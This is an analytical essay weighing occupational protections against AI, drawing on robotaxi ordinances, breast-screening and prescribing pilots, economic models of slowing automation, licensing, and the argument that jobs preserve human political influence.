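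The Minneapolis city council passed an ordinance that would have put a human safety monitor in every driverless taxi. The proposal required companies to pay the monitors at least the minimum wage, according to Rogelberg's *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (2026). At $16 an hour and an average speed of 15 miles an hour, a monitor would add more than $1 to the cost of every mile. Mayor Jacob Frey called the ordinance a back-door ban and vetoed it. On October 15, 2026, an override attempt won seven of the nine votes it needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). Supporters said the rules would protect thousands of rideshare jobs, and they plan to try again.

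A union can win without getting a new rule passed, as happened in Massachusetts. The App Drivers Union, which represents over 70,000 gig workers there, objected to a provision in an economic development bill that would have legalized driverless ride services, and the governor's office dropped it. Wilkins (2026) relays this account from the Boston Globe in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*. In October, drivers' unions rallied against Waymo in Cambridge. Speakers at a committee hearing warned of economic and safety risks, according to Petersen (2026) in *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*.

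As of June 2026, Waymo was operating in ten American cities, but New York City had kept it out. Popa attributes this to the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions (*New York City has defeated Waymo*, 2026). Tesla began testing its own taxis there later that year, but it must keep a driver behind the wheel (Khalifeh, *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City*, 2026).

The companies are organized too, and Uber and Waymo together spent more than $15 million lobbying New York State officials in the first half of 2026. Jefferson's *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (2026) reports that $12.7 million of that came from an Uber-backed group that wanted changes to insurance. In September a new Waymo-backed group began campaigning for driverless cars in the state in the name of traffic safety. Jefferson is openly sceptical of the group's motives in *Waymo-Backed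 Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (2026). Both sides in New York therefore argue from public safety while having a lot of money or work at stake.

### A worked example for one city

Waymo's cars drive over 4 million miles a week, or about 200 million a year. Suppose that without restrictions they would drive a tenth of that, 20 million miles a year, in one more city, and that every mile would replace one driven by a person. Across Waymo's cities, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo has 0.67, a difference of 3.1. At those rates, each year of delay would mean 62 more injury crashes. For crashes with serious injuries, the rates are 0.21 and 0.01, so each year of delay would mean 4 more.

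| Assumptions | Extra injury crashes | Extra serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Two years of delay, average crash rates | 124 | 8 |
| The same, with Phoenix's crash rates | 56 | 4 |
| The same, with San Francisco's crash rates | 242 | 15 |
| Average rates, but half the miles replace no driving | 49 | 4 |
| Average rates, but the rule causes only six months of delay | 31 | 2 |

The fourth row accounts for passengers who would otherwise have taken the subway or stayed home. Their trips add cars to the road, and even safe cars sometimes crash. This could matter a good deal in New York City, where many people take the subway. The row leaves out any risk those passengers would have faced on foot or on a train.

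Delay also keeps drivers in work. If a full-time taxi driver covers 40,000 miles a year, 20 million miles is work for 500 people. By the estimate in the first row, keeping 500 drivers in their current work for two years would result in eight additional crashes in the city that seriously hurt or kill someone, and more than a hundred that cause less serious injuries.

The six-month row may be realistic in some places, because unions are not the only obstacle to driverless vehicles. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes wariness among the public as well. Federal design rules written for cars with drivers have also held some vehicles back, and regulators only began to allow taxis without steering wheels in July 2026, according to *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Associated Press, 2026). Waymo was still testing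 with people at the wheel when the Minneapolis council voted, so if the ordinance had survived, nobody could yet have said how much it would delay the first driverless passenger ride.

### Is it better to wait for a safer car?

A decade ago the main question was whether to allow driverless cars that were only slightly safer than people. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used a model to compare allowing the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Allowing them early saved more lives in nearly every scenario, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades. A slightly safer car prevents some deaths straight away, and experience on the road can help its makers improve it.

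Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes exceeds RAND's 75 percent mark but falls short of the 90 percent one. The debate over cars that are only slightly safer than people therefore mostly no longer applies to Waymo's taxis in its current cities, though it still matters for newer companies, trucks and driving in snow. RAND's model counted deaths, however, which are still too rare in Waymo's data to compare with much precision.

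The argument for allowing driverless cars early also assumes that regulators can tell a slightly safer car from a slightly more dangerous one, which takes many millions of miles of driving. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, struck a woman whom another car had knocked into its path and dragged her. California suspended the company's driverless permits. An early product can be worse than its record suggests because the record is short, and a single bad crash may set back safer competitors as well. These risks are a reasonable argument for permits that expand as evidence of safety accumulates. They are a weaker argument for permanently requiring a person on board, since that requirement would remain even if the evidence improved.

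### AI in breast cancer screening

Unlike driverless cars, AI in medicine has been tested in a large randomized trial. In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains.

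In an interim safety analysis of 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that this difference just missed statistical significance and that the false-positive rate was 1.5 percent in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarizes later results, in which screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29 percent, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent.

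Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some tumours would never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after a mammogram that seemed clear. If AI finds dangerous tumours earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers. MASAI found 12 percent fewer in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial aimed to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse than double reading, and it did. This is strong evidence that AI can cut the reading work by almost half without missing more cancers, but weaker evidence that it saves lives.

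The delay formula is harder to apply to breast screening than to cars. A programme that screens 100,000 women a year without AI would find about 140 fewer cancers at screening. But doctors would find many of these later, and the harm from waiting depends on how fast each tumour grows. The effect on radiologists' time is clearer. Double reading of 100,000 mammograms takes 200,000 readings, and a 44 percent cut would save 88,000 of them.

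A rule that a radiologist must read every mammogram would have made no difference to the women in the MASAI trial, since a radiologist read all of them. A rule requiring two radiologists to read each mammogram would lose most of the time AI saved, though the extra cancers might still be found.

### Did radiologists slow AI down?

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them within about five years. A decade later, screening programmes are short of radiologists. Radiology is a natural place to check whether a well-paid profession can hold back AI by resisting it.

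Resistance does not seem to explain much of the delay in AI that assists radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that Germany's national screening programme already uses such software. According to the same study, the workload is likely to grow as guidelines extend screening to younger and older women. Radiologists who have more mammograms than they can read have little reason to fear a tool that takes some of them away. Some of the delay was also unavoidable, because researchers had to wait for interval cancers to appear.

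It is harder to say why software does not read mammograms alone. European guidelines recommend double reading to miss fewer cancers, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, but a shortage of experienced readers makes this difficult to sustain in several countries. Doctors help write such guidelines, so self-interest could play some part, but caution alone would be enough to explain the recommendation.

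Gaps in the performance of screening software are a reason for caution. In Norwegian data, a newer version of one model gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent for the older version. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share was 44.5 percent, against 45.0 percent before. The upgrade made the software agree more with radiologists about the cancers they caught, but no better at flagging the ones they missed. A programme that used the software alone could not count on it to make up for the radiologists it replaced.

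Liability and payment can block autonomous AI even if it works well. A hospital that lets software clear a mammogram cannot cite a radiologist's judgment if the patient later sues. If an insurer pays only when a physician interprets the image, the hospital also loses its fee. Occupational protection can contribute to these obstacles, since an insurer may insist on a physician partly because licensing law does. But repealing the licensing rule would not by itself change the insurer's contract, so the delay might continue.

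A better test would compare places that use the same software and pay for it the same way but have different rules on who must read the scans. Without such a comparison, the radiology case suggests that critics of protection should not assume the profession caused all of the delay between a promising AI result and its routine use.

### Utah's staged pilots of AI prescribing

Utah has tried to let AI do protected work while limiting the risk from early products. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for companies that agree to close monitoring. The first prescribing pilot began around the start of 2026 with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs for chronic conditions. Fortune (2026) reported that state officials hoped to cut costs, prevent gaps in treatment and relieve doctors, especially in rural areas.

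In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. They review renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they are sent, and from then on review only random samples. The AI may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician.

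In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after it launched. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), mainly because physicians were still approving every renewal. That reason will no longer apply once the AI starts issuing renewals before anyone checks them. In *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026), Hooper Lundy & Bookman expects similar disputes in other states. Utah's board is only advisory, so its opposition did not stop the pilot, but the state has since set up a joint working group with it.

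The early results are mildly reassuring. Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. The reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, and either that physician or a second one agreed with 97 percent. When the AI declined to renew, physicians thought it overly cautious 31 percent of the time. However, the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Utah has since added an outside check of the data, clarified who is liable and removed one drug from the list.

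A stage with few cases can reveal common mistakes but may miss rare ones. If physicians review 250 patients' renewals and find no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After 1,250 patients without one, the upper limit falls to about 0.24 percent, or roughly 1 in 400. At that rate, 100,000 renewals a year would still include about 240 dangerous errors. Continued sampling can narrow the range further if the samples are large enough.

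Measuring agreement with physicians also leaves out the patients who would otherwise have gone without their medicine. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30 percent of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. The product of these figures, 37,500 deaths a year, should not go into the delay formula because it includes people who cannot afford their drugs, and many of the others would eventually get a renewal from a doctor. A useful estimate would compare how often similar patients run out of medicine with and without the service.

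In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health issue initial prescriptions for acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, of 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. Later reviews cover only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from approved topical treatments, and it does not treat severe acne. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations.

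The pilot is due to end on October 5, 2027. Utah can waive its own rules but not federal law, which could still obstruct the pilot. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), asks whether the software is a medical device that needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, and whether federal law allows anyone but a licensed human to prescribe.

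## When slower automation can leave most people better off

Delaying automation hurts customers and patients, but it can help the workers whose jobs AI would take by giving them longer to find other work. Several economists have tried to estimate whether that help outweighs the harm, and for how long. Most conclude that governments should slow automation modestly for a few decades and then stop slowing it. Their argument does not depend on whether people would otherwise lose influence over firms and governments.

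### Workers who cannot borrow until their pay recovers

In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) start from two difficulties that displaced workers face. Moving to a new occupation takes time, and workers can rarely borrow much against what they may earn in five years. Their income therefore drops and later partly recovers, and in the meantime they may have to cut back on food and housing.

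Automation can happen too fast when workers can't borrow against later income. Suppose slower automation would let a machine operator earn $6,000 more over the next few years and $8,000 less after that, with both sums converted to today's money at the market interest rate. If she could borrow freely, she would prefer fast automation, which leaves her $2,000 richer overall. But if she has no savings and no credit, a dollar now may be worth $1.50 of later income to her. She would then value the extra $6,000 at $9,000, which is more than the $8,000 she loses later. Her employer still automates quickly because it weighs present against future profits at the market interest rate.

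The problem is therefore waste as well as unfairness. Beraja and Zorzi prove that, in a simple version of their model, a government could combine a tax on automation with measures that affect how workers change jobs to make displaced workers better off without making other workers worse off.

The working paper by Beraja and Zorzi (2022) reported a welfare gain of 4 percent from slowing automation, and a university news release by Amy Olson (2022), *Slowing down automation may have economic benefits*, relayed their advice to halve its speed. The published version supports a smaller slowdown and reports a smaller overall gain, equivalent to a permanent 0.2 percent rise in consumption. Its best policy lengthens the half-life of automation, the time it takes to get halfway to its final level, from 16 to 22 years, which reduces the speed by about a quarter. The tax on investment in automation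 starts at about 5 percent, rises to about 7 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25.

Workers who start out in automatable occupations gain 0.80 percent from slower automation, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent. Automatable occupations employed about 56 percent of American workers in 1980, when the simulation begins, so slower automation leaves most of the original workforce better off and everyone else slightly worse off.

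These figures come from a model fitted to the decline of routine jobs, such as welding and filing, in the United States. Beraja and Zorzi assume that workers cannot borrow, that they permanently lose 18 percent of their productivity when they first change occupation, and that unemployment benefits replace 40 percent of their pay. The total gain changes little when they assume that workers have less in savings or change occupation less often, but it grows if the pay of automated workers falls behind faster than it did in the American data, which could well happen with AI.

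A government could also pay the displaced workers. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements would have to give the average displaced worker $19,116 to help as much as the tax does, or about $1.1 trillion in total. That is roughly 40 times the value of the American programme for workers displaced by trade. The money would go to workers, but a legislature would have to raise it.

### How strong a brake, and for how long

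Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on the borrowing problem. In their model, nobody can insure against a new technology taking over their kind of work, and a dollar does more good for people whose income has dropped. They estimate from data on American routine jobs that only 2.7 percent of affected workers moved to unaffected work each year, a rate that would leave half still in declining jobs after 25 years. The best response would have been a tax on automation of 7.5 to 10 percent from 1985 to 1995, falling to 1 percent by 2020 if the government phased it out as fast as the model allows.

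However, Lehr and Restrepo found no benefit from slowing the technology itself. A small tax deters firms only where a machine is barely cheaper than a worker, so the economy loses little, and the government can share out the revenue. Slower technical progress makes machines more expensive everywhere, including where they save the most money.

Two other models start from inequality and assume that a government can see how much people earn but cannot tax them by the kind of work they do. A tax on robots gets around this by narrowing the pay gap before income tax applies. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017), people choose routine or non-routine work before their careers begin and can never switch. In a revised version, the best robot tax is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next and 0.6 percent in the one after. It then falls to zero, because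 the workers who could not switch have retired and younger people were able to choose non-routine work.

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, make fewer assumptions about how robots replace people. They derive the tax from measurements of how robots change wages at different income levels. In an April 2022 draft, they estimated it at 3.78 to 6.42 percent. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, reports that the published range was 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value. Werning told him that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

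| Model | Why a brake helps | Tax on automation | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers cannot borrow until their pay recovers | About 5%, rising to about 7% | Near zero by year 25 |
| Lehr and Restrepo | Workers leave declining jobs slowly and have no insurance | 7.5–10% in the first decade | Down to 1% after 35 years in the fastest phase-out |
| Rebelo and colleagues | Routine workers cannot switch, and income tax cannot single them out | 5.1%, then 2.2%, then 0.6% | Zero after three decades |
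| Costinot and Werning | Robots widen pay gaps that income tax cannot fully correct | 1–3.7% | No set date, but it may fall as robots spread |

A tax may also be useful because some automation displaces workers while adding little to productivity. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue that this is typical of tasks that firms find barely worth automating. Suppose a call-centre worker costs an employer $50,000 a year, but the best other use of the worker's time is worth only $40,000, because of taxes on wages or because good jobs are hard to find. Software that does the job for $48,000 saves the employer $2,000, but society spends $48,000 to free up time worth $40,000. A 5 percent tax would raise the software's cost to $50,400, so the employer would keep the worker. The same tax would have little effect on automation that saves a lot of money.

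Governments could begin by removing incentives to automate. Beraja and Zorzi note that American taxes favour automation, and that lowering these subsidies while workers adjust may be enough. South Korea has cut its tax credits for automation. Beraja and Zorzi also suggest making firms pay severance or higher payroll taxes after they automate jobs away.

### Whether AI changes the result

The models above mostly describe industrial robots and the office software of past decades. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, asks what happens if AI spreads much faster but ends up doing the same amount of work. He assumes that AI will eventually take over 35 percent of work and has already taken over a tenth of that share. Adoption goes from 10 to 90 percent of its final level in 14.6 years in his slow case and 4.4 years in his fast case.

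Speed matters in this model because instructors and training places are limited. If workers lose their jobs faster than they can be retrained, the queue for retraining grows, and some people give up and retire or go onto disability benefits. About 31.5 percent of the workforce loses its job in both the slow and fast cases. Of those workers, 8 percent leave the labour force permanently in the slow case and 26 percent in the fast case, a difference equal to 5.7 percent of the whole workforce.

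Fast adoption also brings the benefits of AI sooner. On Levy Yeyati's measure of welfare, these earlier benefits make up for the harm if AI eventually raises labour productivity by at least 7.2 percent. He compares this threshold with two OECD-based estimates of the gain, 4.1 and 9.4 percent, so the fast pace is worthwhile only on the higher estimate. He assumes that the free time of people who leave work is worth 58 percent of the pay they give up. If it is worth only 30 percent, the threshold rises to 9.5 percent, and the fast pace is not worthwhile on either estimate.

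It is unclear whether better AI strengthens or weakens the case for slowing automation. Both OECD estimates date from 2024 and may be too low, because AI has improved so much since then. Higher estimates would favour faster automation. But more capable AI would probably also displace more people, and if it takes over 45 percent of work instead of 35 percent, the threshold rises from 7.2 to 9.9 percent.

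Governments could also expand retraining instead of slowing AI. In the model, doubling annual retraining capacity lowers the threshold to 3.4 percent, below even the lower OECD estimate. *Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) uses a related model and finds that the best pace of automation is faster when displaced workers are young, because older workers are less likely to complete retraining.

All of this assumes that displaced workers can find work in other occupations. Zorzi would end the tax because new generations can train for occupations less at risk of automation. If AI can soon do those jobs too, slower automation would still spread out the losses, but neither retraining nor waiting for one generation to retire would end the problem.

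*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives a different reason to think that AI will spread too fast. Displaced workers are also customers, and each firm ignores the sales that its layoffs cost its rivals. Suppose AI can do a $50,000 job for $15,000, saving the employer $35,000. The worker recovers 30 percent of the lost pay and would have spent half of the unrecovered $35,000 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $17,500 in sales. If it has ten equal firms, the one that made the layoff bears only $1,750 of that loss. With these proportions and many competitors, firms automate twice as much as would maximize their combined profits.

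Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task can fully correct this. In the example, the tax would be $15,750, which equals the sales the other nine firms lose because of the layoff. That is more than the AI costs and far above the taxes in the older models. The tax would shrink only as displaced workers found new income, and its revenue could help them do that by paying for retraining.

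Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's result deserves less weight as a guide to how much to slow automation, because the proportions are illustrative. In their basic model, the industry also produces as much after the layoffs as before, so weaker demand lowers the price and the remaining customers pay less. Their calculation includes workers' income and firms' profits, but not that saving.

### Why occupational protection is a poor substitute

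These models support slowing automation across the whole economy with a measure that costs firms a few percent and fades over a few decades. A ban on AI in one occupation is a much stronger restriction. In the wills example, a 10 percent tax would raise the software's cost from $100 to $110, still far below the $250 that lawyers would need to charge. The tax would have to exceed 150 percent to keep lawyers in the business, and a ban has the same effect without raising any revenue. The ban might still be justified if the software's mistakes did enough harm, but not as a way to ease lawyers into other work.

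Occupational protection also tends to help workers who need it less. Beraja and Zorzi's argument applies to workers who have little savings and cannot borrow. Many taxi drivers probably fit that description, but most established doctors and lawyers do not. The occupations with the strongest professional associations are often the ones whose members could best afford a transition. If rules keep AI out of those occupations, developers may also try harder to sell it to employers of unorganized workers, and those workers would then lose their jobs sooner.

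Even within an occupation, the people who need help may not be the ones who decide what to protect. In a model by Asriyan and co-authors (2026), automating junior work lowers pay early in a career, so fewer people enter and experienced workers become scarce. Workers who are already experienced gain, because they earn the higher senior wages without having had to accept the lower junior wages first. A professional association run by senior members might therefore protect their own tasks from AI and let entry-level tasks be automated.

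The end date is harder to secure in practice than in the models. Rebelo and colleagues point out that every later government would be tempted to break their schedule. By the time the robot tax was due to fall, some younger people would have chosen routine work, and extending the tax would help them. If people expected the extension, fewer would train for non-routine work. A rule protecting an occupation has the same weakness, and there is also an organized group that wants to keep it.

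Defenders of these protections can reply that a general policy to slow automation is not available. European Union policymakers considered a robot tax and did not adopt one, and most existing measures are narrow, such as Nevada's excise tax on autonomous vehicles. If the choice is between protecting some workers and protecting none, a narrow rule could do good if the workers it covered were poor and slow to find other jobs. But this argument supports only particular rules, each of which would have to be worth its cost to customers.

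Some union contracts come closer to the best policies in the models. Under the Eastern Illinois University agreement, current workers keep their income, younger people have a reason to choose other work, and the protection probably fades as the staff retires. The agreement is much like Rebelo and colleagues' robot tax, but it covers only one employer's unionized staff.

### When a licence shuts displaced workers out

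In the R Street Institute's *New Technology, Same Anxieties* (2026), Nicholas Thielman and Justin Callais argue that displaced workers need to move into growing occupations and that licensing makes this harder. They would prefer to cut licensing requirements and let private certifiers vouch for quality.

The evidence supports the first part of their argument. *Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, uses data on American workers from 2015 to 2022 to estimate that licensing reduces the probability that a worker enters an occupation by 2.2 percentage points, or 24 percent. Fees and minimum requirements for age and education explain most of the effect. In *Occupational Licensing and Labor Market Fluidity*, Kleiner and Xu (2025) also found that licences keep out people with and without jobs, though the effect was stronger for those with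 jobs.

Blair and Chung found that unemployment rose 27 percent less among licensed workers than among comparable unlicensed ones in two economic downturns. Licensing can therefore protect a therapist's income in a bad year, but it can also keep a laid-off office worker from becoming a therapist. In Levy Yeyati's model, anything that reduces the number of people who can move into new work each year lengthens the queue for that work and pushes more of the people waiting out of the labour force.

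Thielman and Callais also cite a study finding that lighter licensing could offset more than 90 percent of the harm automation does to workers' chances of moving up the income ladder. That figure is a less reliable guide to AI, because the study was about robots and places with lighter licensing may differ in other ways that help workers recover.

Their objection applies to licences, but a rule that excludes only software may not have the same effect. A city that requires every taxi to have a human driver but lets almost anyone become one creates jobs that displaced workers could take. The Illinois therapy act excludes unlicensed people as well as AI, so displaced workers without a licence can't take the jobs it protects.

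### Frey on the cost of holding machines back

The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues against impeding automation in his book *The Technology Trap* (2019) and his essay *The High Cost of Impeding Automation* (2019). In an interview, Aviva Investors' *The technology trap* (2019), he said that before the Industrial Revolution rulers often sided with craft guilds and banned machines that threatened jobs, and that economic growth was slow as a result. FEPS's review of the book, *Automation a boon or bane for workers*, cites Spain, where average incomes hardly rose between the first and eighteenth centuries. The reviewer accepts that this stagnation had many causes, so it doesn't show how much the guilds' resistance slowed growth.

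Frey accepts that machines hurt people. He says the Luddites, the English craftsmen who resisted textile machinery, had good reason to object. Factories replaced them with children, and cheaper cloth did not come close to making up for the income they lost. His main disagreement with the economists who favour slowing automation is over the remedy. He opposes taxing robots or algorithms, because they make societies more productive, and prefers wage insurance, relocation vouchers and more housing near jobs. He thinks many such policies would pay for themselves. That seems plausible for a voucher that gets an unemployed person into work, but less so for wage insurance on the scale Beraja and Zorzi considered.

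Frey's strongest point is about new inventions, which the models mostly leave out. In an interview with the World Economic Forum (2026), he said that if people had done nothing but automate since 1800, they would have cheap textiles and productive farms but no vaccines or computers. The models treat automation as a cheaper way to do existing work. AI may also make new services and discoveries possible, and firms may learn how to build them partly by using AI for ordinary work. Lehr and Restrepo acknowledge that they leave out this kind of learning.

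Even a small effect on innovation could outweigh the benefits of slowing automation. If slower adoption reduced annual growth by an extra 0.1 percentage points for 25 years, incomes would be about 2.5 percent lower, unless later progress made up the difference. By comparison, the whole gain Beraja and Zorzi estimate from slowing automation is worth 0.2 percent of consumption. If the same loss of growth continued for a century because nobody repealed the rule, incomes would be almost 10 percent lower.

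## Whether protected jobs preserve human influence

The economists who want to slow automation are mostly concerned with lost pay, which a government could in principle replace. Kulveit, Douglas and their co-authors worry that people could lose influence, which money might not make up for. If firms and governments stop needing people, they may also stop responding to what people want, even if benefits are generous at first. If that is right, and reserving jobs for people helps prevent it, the public could gain from occupational protection even where it makes wills more expensive and roads more dangerous.

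### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but only because they are under pressure to do so. People apply some of this pressure on purpose, for example by voting, and the rest comes from institutions' need for people's work. This second kind of pressure may be more important, and it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

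People are both workers and customers in the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and most people can spend because they earn wages. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other tasks. AI could take over nearly all cognitive work, including whatever people might have moved to. Wages would then make up a smaller share of income, and people would have less influence as customers. Employers also have reasons to switch early, because payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules apply to human workers, while few comparable rules apply to software. Once people expect AI to take over a job, fewer of them train for it, and the shortage then makes automation more necessary.

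States depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and run the administration and the courts. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research that links this dependence to the spread of schooling and voting rights. They say autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education, which helped turn both countries into democracies about two generations later. Even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders, but a government with AI for surveillance, policing and combat could put down a revolt without worrying whether its soldiers would obey.

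Culture depends on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruins its followers usually dies out with them, which limits the harm it can do. If AI systems write and pass on much of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading even after it has ruined the people who believed it.

People could use one of these systems to repair another, for instance by electing a government that taxes AI companies and shares out the money. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. It would protect people's incomes, but only for as long as the state acted in their interest. Companies that grow rich on AI can spend more on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. A government that pays most people's income also gains power over them just as it stops needing their taxes.

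People might live comfortably, perhaps better than today, but have little say in where the economy or the government is heading. In a worse outcome, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until they struggled to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, people would still have a good deal of necessary work to do. Protection would then matter less, because the software it kept out would be less capable.

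*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, poses a more direct challenge by predicting that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. A politician who needs votes has a reason to please voters even if the government doesn't need their taxes. Retired people are an encouraging example, because they do little paid work but are among the most powerful groups in Western politics. However, they live alongside younger people who staff the army and the power stations and expect to retire themselves. Nobody knows how well voting would protect people if the whole population did little paid work.

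### Governments that live on oil

The nearest real-world comparison is the rentier state, whose government gets most of its income from sources such as oil instead of taxes on its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues use it to show that governments can become more independent of citizens whose money they do not need. Citizens who pay little tax tend to get less involved in politics, and the government can use oil money to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would be in much the same position.

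*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich. Saudi citizens pay no income tax and get free public healthcare, but they cannot vote their government out, so their situation is much closer to the milder version of disempowerment than to the worse one.

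Norway is a counterexample. It earns a great deal from oil and is one of the most democratic countries in the world, probably in part because it was already a democracy when it found the oil. Political scientists still disagree about how much oil weakens democracy elsewhere, since many oil states were autocracies to begin with. If other established democracies are like Norway, they might live on AI profits without becoming much less democratic. But even an oil state needs people as soldiers, police officers and clerks. AI could do those jobs too, so the comparison with oil may understate the danger.

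### Workers' shrinking share of American income

If people are losing economic influence, the labour share (the part of national income paid to workers) should fall. Kulveit and colleagues suggest it as one indicator to watch. In 2025 they described the American share as remarkably stable, at around 60 percent for over a century.

The official quarterly series for labor's share, which covers nonfarm businesses, looks less stable. It peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960, according to a chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives 63.9 percent for early 2000 and 53.7 percent for the first quarter of 2026. The share then fell to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. A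 different measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter. The news outlet Main Street Independent (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

AI can explain little of the fall in labor's share of national income. The share began falling in 2001, according to a speech by the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). It has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, so most of the drop came long before ChatGPT. The economist Gregory Daco thinks the recent productivity gains also predate AI, according to Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026).

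The figures are also a poor test of the hypothesis because the labour share measures what workers earn, while their leverage depends on what would happen if they stopped working. Phillips writes that labour's bargaining position has worsened markedly in the last half-decade, but a dock worker whose pay has stagnated can still help to close a port. If influence moved in step with the labour share, Americans would have lost about a sixth of their influence since 2000, and nobody can say whether they have.

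### The case for reserving jobs

Kulveit and colleagues do not apply their argument to licences or union contracts, and nobody seems to have published a full case for protecting occupations on these grounds, so the case here is built from their premises. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) come closest in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*. They cite the loss of influence as a reason for AI safety researchers to protect meaningful work, but the remedies they list, such as support for displaced workers and royalties for creative workers, are quite different from reserving jobs for people.

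The argument for protecting jobs is that institutions answer to people partly because they need them. AI will remove that need unless something else keeps people necessary, which a law can do by requiring institutions to employ them. A hospital that must employ doctors has to pay them and take some notice of their objections. Taxes on their wages keep some public revenue coming from work, and their associations can fund lobbying and lawsuits. Because losing influence in one part of society speeds up its loss in others, keeping it in the workplace also helps to protect it in politics. The loss may be permanent, so on this view the drawbacks of protection are worth accepting to gain time to find a better solution.

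Protection could also preserve the skills a country would need if it later decided to rely less on AI. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) uses the term "capability debt" for what builds up when employers maintain output by running down human skill, review and apprenticeship. A country that trained no doctors for twenty years could not easily go back to human medicine, even if its voters wanted to. A rule that kept several thousand students a year in training would preserve that option.

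Kulveit and colleagues suggest remedies that overlap with this case, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI's autonomy in specific fields, and taxes on AI revenue that would partly subsidize human participation in key sectors.

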